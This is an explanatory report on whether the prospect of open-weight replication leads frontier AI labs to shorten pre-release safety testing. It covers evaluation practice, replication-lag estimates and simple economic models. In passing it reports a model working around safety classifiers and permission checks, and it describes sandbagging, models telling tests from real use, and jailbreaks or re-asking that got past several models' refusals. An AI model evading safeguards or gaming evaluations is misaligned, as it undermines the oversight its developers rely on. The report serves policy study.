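# Open replication and the time frontier AI labs give to safety testing before release

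## What are open replication and pre-release safety testing?

Open replication happens when someone releases an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) that roughly matches an existing closed model, which outsiders can use only through its developer's service. Pre-release safety testing is done between the end of training and public release to find out what a new model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. A frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) can charge the most for a model while nobody else offers its equal. If the lab expects a free equivalent within months, it may have reason to release sooner, and testing is one of the few steps it can still shorten once training has ended. Whether labs behave this way is disputed, and some economic theory suggests the opposite.

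### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a general-purpose model. In pre-training, developers spend weeks or months feeding the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, usually alternating this work with tests until the model meets their specifications. They then add filters, tools and an interface, and deploy the system inside the company or to the public.

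The American lab Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The model's training data run to June 2026, so the last of the training and all tests of the finished model had to fit into one summer. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff had already tested several "snapshots", copies saved at various points during training. They judged the model's risk from the release candidate together with the trend across the earlier snapshots. A lab that tests snapshots can release a model soon after training ends without having tested it less, so counting only the days between the end of training and release leaves out part of the testing.

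Internal use comes next, and often overlaps with testing. Employees use the model for real work while the company monitors it. Anthropic's monitoring caught Fable 5.1's underlying model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI required alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model keeps to its intended goals and limits) before internal use, then restricted the model for an initial period before more employees could use it as a coding agent. Internal use also matters economically, because a lab gets some of the model's value while it waits to release it.

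Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could help a malicious person do, or could do by itself. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, typically test for capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research organisation METR found that most labs compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels at which a model would pose severe risk without stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic gave the new model virology questions with images, on which it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Specialists also tried to work out catastrophic scenarios with the model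 and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. The specialists generally used an earlier version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the ability being tested. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached this threshold but not the next one, at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

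These methods take very different amounts of time. An automated question set needs a model snapshot and computing time, while an expert panel needs people, sessions and graders. Anthropic says it may skip the most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. That may well be sensible, but it shows how a lab can test less without changing the release date.

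Behavioural tests check whether a model, given the choice, tends to mislead users, overstep its authorisation or deliberately do badly on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. In safeguard tests, people or other AI models try to get past a model's protections with "jailbreaks", prompts meant to extract harmful help. In one series of these tests for Astra, OpenAI let automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns and counted the defence as successful only if it held in every attempt the attacker was allowed.

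Most of this work happens inside the lab. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself, and METR was among the outside testers. For Astra, OpenAI brought in the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI examined how well an observer could follow the model's reasoning, but it could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent (acting over many steps with tools), and limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Both labs are now expanding this work, though Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the evaluators.

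More days of testing do not automatically produce more knowledge about a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. It also says that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Testing time and thoroughness therefore need to be measured separately. Even the published durations are hard to interpret, because access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation, as miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

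Labs can release a model in stages, and this staged release makes the release date less definite. Anthropic released the same trained model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is for vetted people and organisations. OpenAI let a limited set of organisations use Astra first and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

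### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the parameters, or numbers, that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training consists largely of finding them, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves the term "open-source" for releases that include more than the weights, such as the training data and code, which most developers of "open" models withhold.

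The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, so after release it can still ban a user, withdraw the model or replace a weak filter for everyone at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes that later model's safeguards, which pass many flagged questions on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. This works only because every question goes through Anthropic's own service.

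Publishing the weights ends that control. People can copy the files and pass them on indefinitely, so the developer cannot recall them. They can run the model on private hardware, where the developer cannot see what they ask of it. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the correction protects only those who choose to install it. Users can also remove the model's built-in refusals through further training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but that doing so is irreversible. Their assessment is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open models. They argue that developers should set the warning levels in pre-release tests more conservatively for open models, because they can fix so little after release.

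Openness also has large benefits. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, low cost and safety research that requires access to the weights.

A closed lab can keep testing and fixing its model after launch, so a short test before release is less final for it than for an open developer, and therefore more tempting. Once an equivalent open model exists, the closed lab's filters no longer determine who can use that level of capability. Both points affect the timing of a closed release.

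### Two routes to an open equivalent

An open developer can match a frontier model in two ways. The first is independent replication, in which the developer reaches a matching model through its own research, whether or not the frontier lab has released anything. The second is copying after release, in which the developer learns from the released model. This is mainly done through distillation, which trains one model (the "student") to imitate the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The teacher's developer spent a great deal of money to make those outputs possible. Labs also routinely distil their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a teacher, but it can spread an existing capability quickly.

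Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic is an interested party and uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The timing is still informative, because MiniMax could not query the new model until Anthropic had released it. MiniMax was also training its own model at the time, so the two routes can run side by side.

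The routes have opposite implications for a lab deciding when to release. Suppose an independent developer will finish an equivalent model in month 8 whatever the lab does. The lab gets seven months without an open competitor if it releases in month 1, but only four if it releases in month 4, so each month of testing shortens its lead by a month. Now suppose the open developer can only copy the lab's model and needs five months to do so. The lab then gets a five-month lead whether it releases in month 1 or month 4, because copying can't begin until the release, and waiting also keeps the model out of the copier's reach for longer.

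If both routes are available, the lab's lead lasts until the faster one succeeds. The lead is the smaller of *T* − *r* and *L*, where *r* is the month of release, *T* is the month in which independent work succeeds, and *L* is the number of months that copying takes. With *T* = 8 and *L* = 5, the lab can test until month 3 without losing any of its lead, and each additional month of testing shortens the lead by one month.

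### Payoff, strategy and equilibrium

So far, the lab has only had to plan around a calendar. When a rival is also making choices, economists use game theory. A strategy is a plan of action available to a player, and a payoff is what the player gets once everyone has acted. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

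In this example with invented numbers, two closed labs, A and B, finish equally good models on the same day. Each can test for one month or three. They split a market worth 10 units equally if they release together, but if one releases first, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. This advantage is a first-mover prize, a lasting gain that a lab gets only by releasing before the other. Short testing costs a lab 2 units on average in accidents, repairs and lost trust. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

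| | B tests one month | B tests three months |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests one month** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **A tests three months** | 2, 6 | 5, 5 |

A does better testing for one month than for three, whether B tests for three months (6 against 5) or one (3 against 2). B faces the same choice, so even if neither lab is reckless or mistaken, the only equilibrium is that both test for one month and earn 3 each, although both would have earned 5 by testing for three months.

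Whatever the other lab does, a lab gains 3 units of market by releasing earlier, which is more than the 2 units it loses by testing for less time. If that loss were 4 units, the long test would always be the better choice, and both labs would test for three months. So how long labs test depends not only on competition but also on how much a lab gains by releasing early and how much of the harm from poor testing falls on the lab itself.

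An open developer may differ from B by giving its model away, which lowers the price others can charge, and by setting its release schedule without regard to A's testing. So pressure from open developers can work differently from pressure from closed rivals, even where both seem to push toward an earlier launch.

### The claim as a chain of causes

This report examines the claim that when a frontier lab expects an open equivalent of its model, it has more to lose by delaying release, so it releases the model earlier and tests it less.

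The expectation may be wrong or too vague to act on. AISI estimated that recent open models lag the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, but warned that this does not predict whether open developers will match the latest jumps at the frontier. Customers who pay for reliability or support may also not switch to an open model with similar test scores. The second link does not hold if the open developer depends on copying the lab's model, because delaying the release then delays the copy too, or if the lab gets enough value from internal use that waiting does it little harm.

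A lab that has more to lose from delay may still be unable to release a model earlier, because it lacks the computing power to serve customers or has not finished the safeguards. If it does release earlier, it may be responding to a closed rival's launch rather than to open replication, and the two causes are hard to tell apart from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, but it does not attribute that pressure to open models in particular.

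An earlier release date does not necessarily mean less safety testing. A lab can meet an earlier date by testing more snapshots during training, running evaluations in parallel, or opening the model to a few vetted users while the remaining tests go on. A lab can also cut testing without changing the release date, for example by dropping expert panels.

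## How soon do open models catch up with closed ones?

The best open-weight models of 2026 have scored about as well as closed models released two to seven months before them, depending on the model and the test. This interval is the replication lag. Researchers calculate it by giving both kinds of model the same tests and finding the first closed model that scored as high as the open one.

### Cyber capabilities

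In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro because each may have been the most capable open model in this field when it came out.

The first set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, each calling for a particular skill such as finding a vulnerability, reverse engineering a program or breaking a cipher. AISI rated 18 as solvable by a technical person with little security experience, 25 by someone with one to three years in the field, 19 by someone with three to ten years, and 8 by an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro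 was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when new, so V4-Pro lagged by at least seven months on this range. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

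AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released from January to September 2025. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

But AISI warned against using this figure as a forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps, so its results could not show how long open developers would need to match the newer models.

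Kimi K3, which Moonshot released later in July, still fell well short of the most capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for those American models. The two institutes also asked the models to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

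Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer in August. In late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the open model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined results from many cyber benchmarks and found a longer lag of six to seven months. That would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may have nearly caught up at writing exploits but not in cyber work as a whole.

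### General capabilities

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the most capable open models had trailed the most capable closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points. The gap therefore grew slightly on Epoch's general index, while AISI found that it had shrunk in cyber capabilities. Both findings can be right because the two organisations tested different abilities and compared different periods.

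Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR data that the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. If the task length of closed models doubles every *D* months and the ratio is *R*, open models lag by *D* × log₂ *R* months. With *D* = 5.5 and *R* = 1.74, the lag is about 4.4 months. The lag can also shrink without open models becoming relatively better, because it depends on how fast closed models improve. If closed models doubled their task length every three months, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 2.4 months.

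The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026), used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when the first closed model with at least the same score became publicly available to when the open model's weights did. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on December 1.

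Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag among these. Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company gave Kimi K3 much more post-training instead of training a new model from scratch. An open developer that already has a strong base model may therefore be able to match a new closed release within weeks.

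By December 3, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. The gap had grown because another 29 days had passed without any open developer publishing a better model.

### Why the estimates differ

Several groups measured GLM-5.2 soon after its release, so we can compare their methods on the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it with GPT-5.4 on another Artificial Analysis index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's overall capabilities with those of GPT-5.2. The other two rows come from AISI's study.

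| Tests given to GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| 70 narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| US government tests of overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tasks. Open models do relatively worse on the simulated attack, which requires dozens of steps in the right order, than on narrow cyber tasks that require one skill. The lag may also be different for other abilities. On a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

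Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, or accidentally include the answers in their training data, which inflates scores on public tests more than on private ones. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months. CAISI checked this with PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a gap of 36 points. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repairs, they scored 75.3% and 81%, a gap of less than 6 points. This doesn't prove that Z.ai trained for the public test, because PortBench may be better at separating strong models. Still, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was significantly worse on PortBench than even Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

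A developer can also choose which results to publish. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported. Some tests have become too easy to show any difference between models. On one set of school mathematics problems, CAISI measured 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 100% for GPT-5.5.

Even a perfect test would measure the lag imprecisely, because labs release frontier models only every few months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is more than eight months if it is matched with GPT-5, but five months if it is matched with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both models' scores, so it is unclear which match is better. Averaging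 over many models reduces this imprecision but hides how much the lag varies from one release to the next.

The lag is also hard to measure because researchers count from release dates, and labs finish their models earlier. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores privately well before he could observe them. Open developers also hold models back. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23, twelve days before it published the weights. The lag was only 52 days if measured to that earlier date.

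The measured lag is the time between the two models' completion, plus the time the open developer holds its model back, minus the time the closed lab holds back its own. Suppose an open developer finishes a matching model six months after the closed lab, through independent research. If the closed lab spends two months on testing and the open developer half a month, outsiders will measure a lag of four and a half months. If the closed lab tests for another month, they will measure three and a half, even though the open developer is no faster. So a shrinking lag, which could be a reason to shorten testing, could also be a result of longer testing.

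### What a lab can know in advance

When a lab decides how long to test a new model, it has to estimate how long open models will take to match it. Past lags are an imperfect guide, partly because most of the methods above measure something slightly different.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, closed the gap between open models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, according to a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That was more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yet on Raschka's index, the same Llama model was only 71 days behind the frontier. The two comparisons use different tests, but their results are compatible, because when open developers finally caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they passed it and landed close to much newer models. A lab in OpenAI's position would have cared about the longer lag.

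A related problem is that averages of completed catch-ups leave out leads that have not ended. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on Raschka's index and the best open model had 337, and nobody could yet know how long that lead would last. If open developers take unusually long to match Fable 5.2, the averages published today will have been too low as forecasts.

Forecasts have also changed quickly, and some have been wrong. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended a trend line from earlier benchmark results and predicted that open models would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, thought that the release of Kimi K3 alone had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. A lab planning a release that summer might have had to halve its estimate of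 the gap within a week.

Uncertainty about when an open equivalent will appear can give a lab reason to test for less time, even if the average forecast stays the same. If a lab that has just finished training is sure that an independent open equivalent will appear in month 6, it can test until month 4 and still release first. If the open model is equally likely to appear in month 3 or month 9, the average is still six months, but a lab that tests until month 4 has an even chance of coming second. The lab then has reason to stop testing sooner if most of its model's value depends on being first.

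If the lab instead earns a steady amount for each month without an open competitor, it loses slightly less by waiting when the open model's arrival is uncertain. In the certain case, releasing in month 4 instead of month 1 shortens its lead from five months to two, a loss of three. In the uncertain case, the average lead falls from five months to two and a half, a smaller loss because if the open model arrives in month 3, the lab has no lead left to lose after that. A lab's response therefore depends on what kind of advantage it expects from its lead, as well as how long it expects the lead to be.

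### Safeguards on open models

Open models have come closer to closed ones in capability than in protection against misuse. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

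CAISI got a more mixed result. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused to develop exploits when CAISI presented the work as a technical task and stated no malicious purpose. The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference from SaferAI's result. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

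Other open models have had similar weaknesses. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their protections switched on. All these tests probably understate the problem because they relied on prompts alone, and anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away.

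Closed models can be jailbroken too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported, though their developers can still fix those flaws. Weak refusals can also help defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models had refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, Blanco reports, citing Lambert. That is mildly reassuring, though attackers rarely disclose which tools they used.

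Some open developers have begun to take precautions before they publish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed cyberattack material from its training data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The company announced the model's reduced hacking ability amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

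Removing training data has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because users can't unlock knowledge the model never learned. But users can add that knowledge through further training. Much of what a hacker needs is also ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

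## What does a lab lose by testing for another month?

A lab that expects an open equivalent within months still has to decide how much another month of testing is worth. The month costs it revenue, and the open model may appear in the meantime, but the lab can find and fix some faults that would have caused harm after release. The illustration below uses numbers invented for this report and leaves out competition from closed rivals.

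### A calculation for one lab

The lab tests a finished model for *T* months, releases it, and then expects to suffer harm of *L* · exp(−*aT*) in accidents, lawsuits, repairs and lost trust. Here exp(*x*) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, *L* is the harm the lab would expect with no testing, and *a* is how fast testing reduces that harm. With *L* = 100 and *a* = 0.5, the expected harm is 61 after one month of testing, 37 after two, 22 after three and 14 after four. Each month removes less harm than the month before, because testers tend to find the obvious faults first.

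Once released, the model earns *m* = 10 a month until newer models make it obsolete. Revenue counts the same whenever it arrives. Because the date of obsolescence is fixed, each month of testing costs the lab a full month of revenue. Fixing the date is reasonable if it depends on other labs' progress, and the date may be soon. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) warns businesses that a model they pay millions for could be outdated by the end of the quarter.

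The third month of testing avoids 14.5 units of harm and costs 10 units of revenue, so it is worthwhile. The fourth month also costs 10 units of revenue but avoids only 8.8 units of harm. The lab therefore stops early in the fourth month, when the harm avoided by testing slightly longer equals the revenue lost. At time *T*, testing reduces harm at a monthly rate of *aL* · exp(−*aT*), which is 50 · exp(−0.5*T*) here. This rate equals the monthly revenue loss of 10 when *T* = 2 · ln 5, or about 3.2 months, at which point 20 units of expected harm remain.

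A lab can also shorten its test by testing better. If more staff and computing power raised *a* to 1, the lab would stop after 2.3 months with only 10 units of harm left, so the shorter test would also be safer. Using the model internally would lengthen the test. If employees got 3 units of value a month from the unreleased model, the lab would lose only 7 units for each month of waiting and would test for 3.9 months. That value may be large in practice. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Anthropic's share prospectus states that the company's models write a large and growing share of its code.

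The closest published model is in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which studies a lab that gives a new AI model to software defenders some weeks before anyone else. The lab's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed penalty for each week of delay. Raising the penalty shortened the best delay, and assuming a bigger jump in capability lengthened it. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best delay was 24 weeks, assuming a weekly penalty equal to 5% of the damage an attacker can do in a week with a fully exposed flaw. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues found no public data from which to estimate the penalty, so they tried values from 0 to 50%.

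Their attackers also stay one model generation behind until the lab's public release. That leaves out open replication, even though 24 weeks is well within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in open models' cyber capabilities.

### How an open equivalent changes the answer

Now suppose an open developer is working independently on an equivalent model and could finish at any time, with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 per month. The average wait is five months, and the probability that no open equivalent exists after *T* months is exp(−0.2*T*). Once one exists, the lab earns *c* = 4 a month instead of 10.

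The lab then loses 4 units for each month it waits, and another 6 only if it would still have had the market to itself. The expected monthly loss is 4 + 6 · exp(−0.2*T*), which equals the harm avoided at about 4.0 months. So the threat of open replication makes this lab test for about 0.8 months longer.

Each month of testing shortens the lab's lead over an independent open developer, but even without an open developer, the lab would lose a month of earnings at the full rate. The open developer reduces the lab's total earnings. It also reduces what the lab can gain by releasing sooner, because the high-earning period may already be over by the time the lab releases. The claim that open replication shortens testing often relies on the drop in total earnings, but the lab's decision depends on how much it gains by releasing sooner.

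The result changes if the lab can win a first-mover prize by releasing before the open equivalent. Suppose the prize is worth 50, or five months of full revenue, and the lab wins it with probability exp(−0.2*T*). Each further month of testing then costs the lab 10 · exp(−0.2*T*) in expected prize money. This raises the total cost of a month to 4 + 16 · exp(−0.2*T*), and the lab stops testing after about 2.6 months.

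How large must the prize be for the threat to shorten testing? Without the threat, the lab stops at *T*₀ = 3.2 months, when another month costs *m*. The threat shortens the test if another month at that point costs more than *m*. If *λ* is the chance rate of replication and *P* is the prize, the condition is

*c* + (*m* − *c* + *λP*) · exp(−*λT*₀) > *m*,

which rearranges to

*P* > (*m* − *c*) · (exp(*λT*₀) − 1) / *λ*.

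With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 6 × 0.904 / 0.2, or about 27, so the prize must exceed 2.7 months of full revenue. A smaller prize still favors an earlier release, but not enough to outweigh the revenue lost by hurrying.

The lab tests longest when copying starts only at release. Testing then doesn't shorten the lab's lead, and each month of testing removes a month from the end of the model's life, when the lab earns only 4. The lab therefore tests until 50 · exp(−0.5*T*) falls to 4, at about 5.1 months. A prize for releasing first makes no difference here, because the copier cannot release first.

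| What the lab expects | Cost of another month of testing | Length of testing | Expected harm left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open equivalent | 10 | 3.2 months | 20 |
| Independent replication, no prize | 4 + 6 · exp(−0.2*T*) | 4.0 months | 13 |
| Independent replication, prize of 50 | 4 + 16 · exp(−0.2*T*) | 2.6 months | 27 |
| Copying after release | 4 | 5.1 months | 8 |

A faster open developer can lead the lab to test for less time or for more. With the prize at 50, the lab tests for 2.8 months if it expects independent replication in ten months on average, and for slightly under 2.6 if it expects it in four. But it tests for 3.1 months if the average wait is two months and for 4.8 if it is one, because it then has little hope of coming first and gains little by releasing before its tests are finished. These waits run from the end of training, whereas published lags run from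 release, so the published lags cannot be used here without adjustment.

### What a month of sales is worth

Real values for *m* and *c* are hard to find, but Anthropic's reported revenue gives a sense of scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) puts it at $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or $5.6 billion a month.

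If Anthropic delayed a model for a month, it would lose the extra revenue that model would bring, not its full monthly revenue of $5.6 billion, because it would still be selling its older models. Its third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than the previous quarter's, an increase of about $1.7 billion a month. That is a very rough guide to the loss, because the increase also had other causes, such as new customers for existing products. A new model can also be worth more than the growth it brings, if it keeps customers who would otherwise have left. Growth that quarter was slow by Anthropic's standards, which Mowshowitz blames partly on models that users disliked and that had become weaker relative to its rivals'.

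How much usage a lab gains from a release seems to vary a lot. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) followed three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models. Usage of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon had more usage than any of the other models, without visibly taking any from them. A new Claude Sonnet mostly replaced older versions of Claude Sonnet. In a case like that, a month's delay costs the lab much less than the new model's sales for the month.

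The fall from *m* to *c* also seems to be far from total. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the aftermath of two strong open releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Between those dates, the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%. Yet weekly usage of those closed models rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.19 trillion tokens, because the whole market grew so quickly.

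*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, treats the marketplace as representative of how people use models. That assumption is doubtful here because OpenRouter's customers can change models very easily. The figures therefore probably overstate how fast a lab would lose large companies with long contracts.

Investors reacted to Kimi K3 as if it threatened other open developers more than closed labs. Shares in Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, fell 35.1% around the release, and MiniMax fell 17.1%. Futures linked to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet listed, fell 1.8% and 5.0%. Taboga warns that company earnings reports and news of the war between the United States and Iran came out on the same days, and that trading in such futures may be thin. Still, the pattern fits Taboga's explanation that customers buy a whole service, including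 software tools, reliable capacity and legal guarantees, which published weights don't provide. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone.

If closed labs are this well protected, open replication should have less effect on how long they test, in either direction. With *c* at 8 instead of 4 and no prize, the lab in the illustration tests for 3.4 months, close to the 3.2 months without any open developer. But the prize needed to shorten testing falls from 27 to 9, because it has a smaller opposing effect to offset.

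### What the first-mover prize consists of

The most obvious thing a lab stands to lose is customers. A company that builds its software around one lab's model must rewrite connections, permissions and internal tests to switch to another, and Taboga counts these switching costs among the main advantages of the American labs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to twelve months, but argues that switching costs last longer. Its example is the coding tool Claude Code, which it credits with 54% of the enterprise coding market.

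*Up the Stack* describes a less secure position for labs, in which leading models differ little and customers can switch between them easily. Both accounts can be true, because sending a question to a different model is easy, while replacing a coding agent that has access to a company's whole codebase is much harder. Even business customers will leave if the savings are large enough, as the startup Lindy did when it reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

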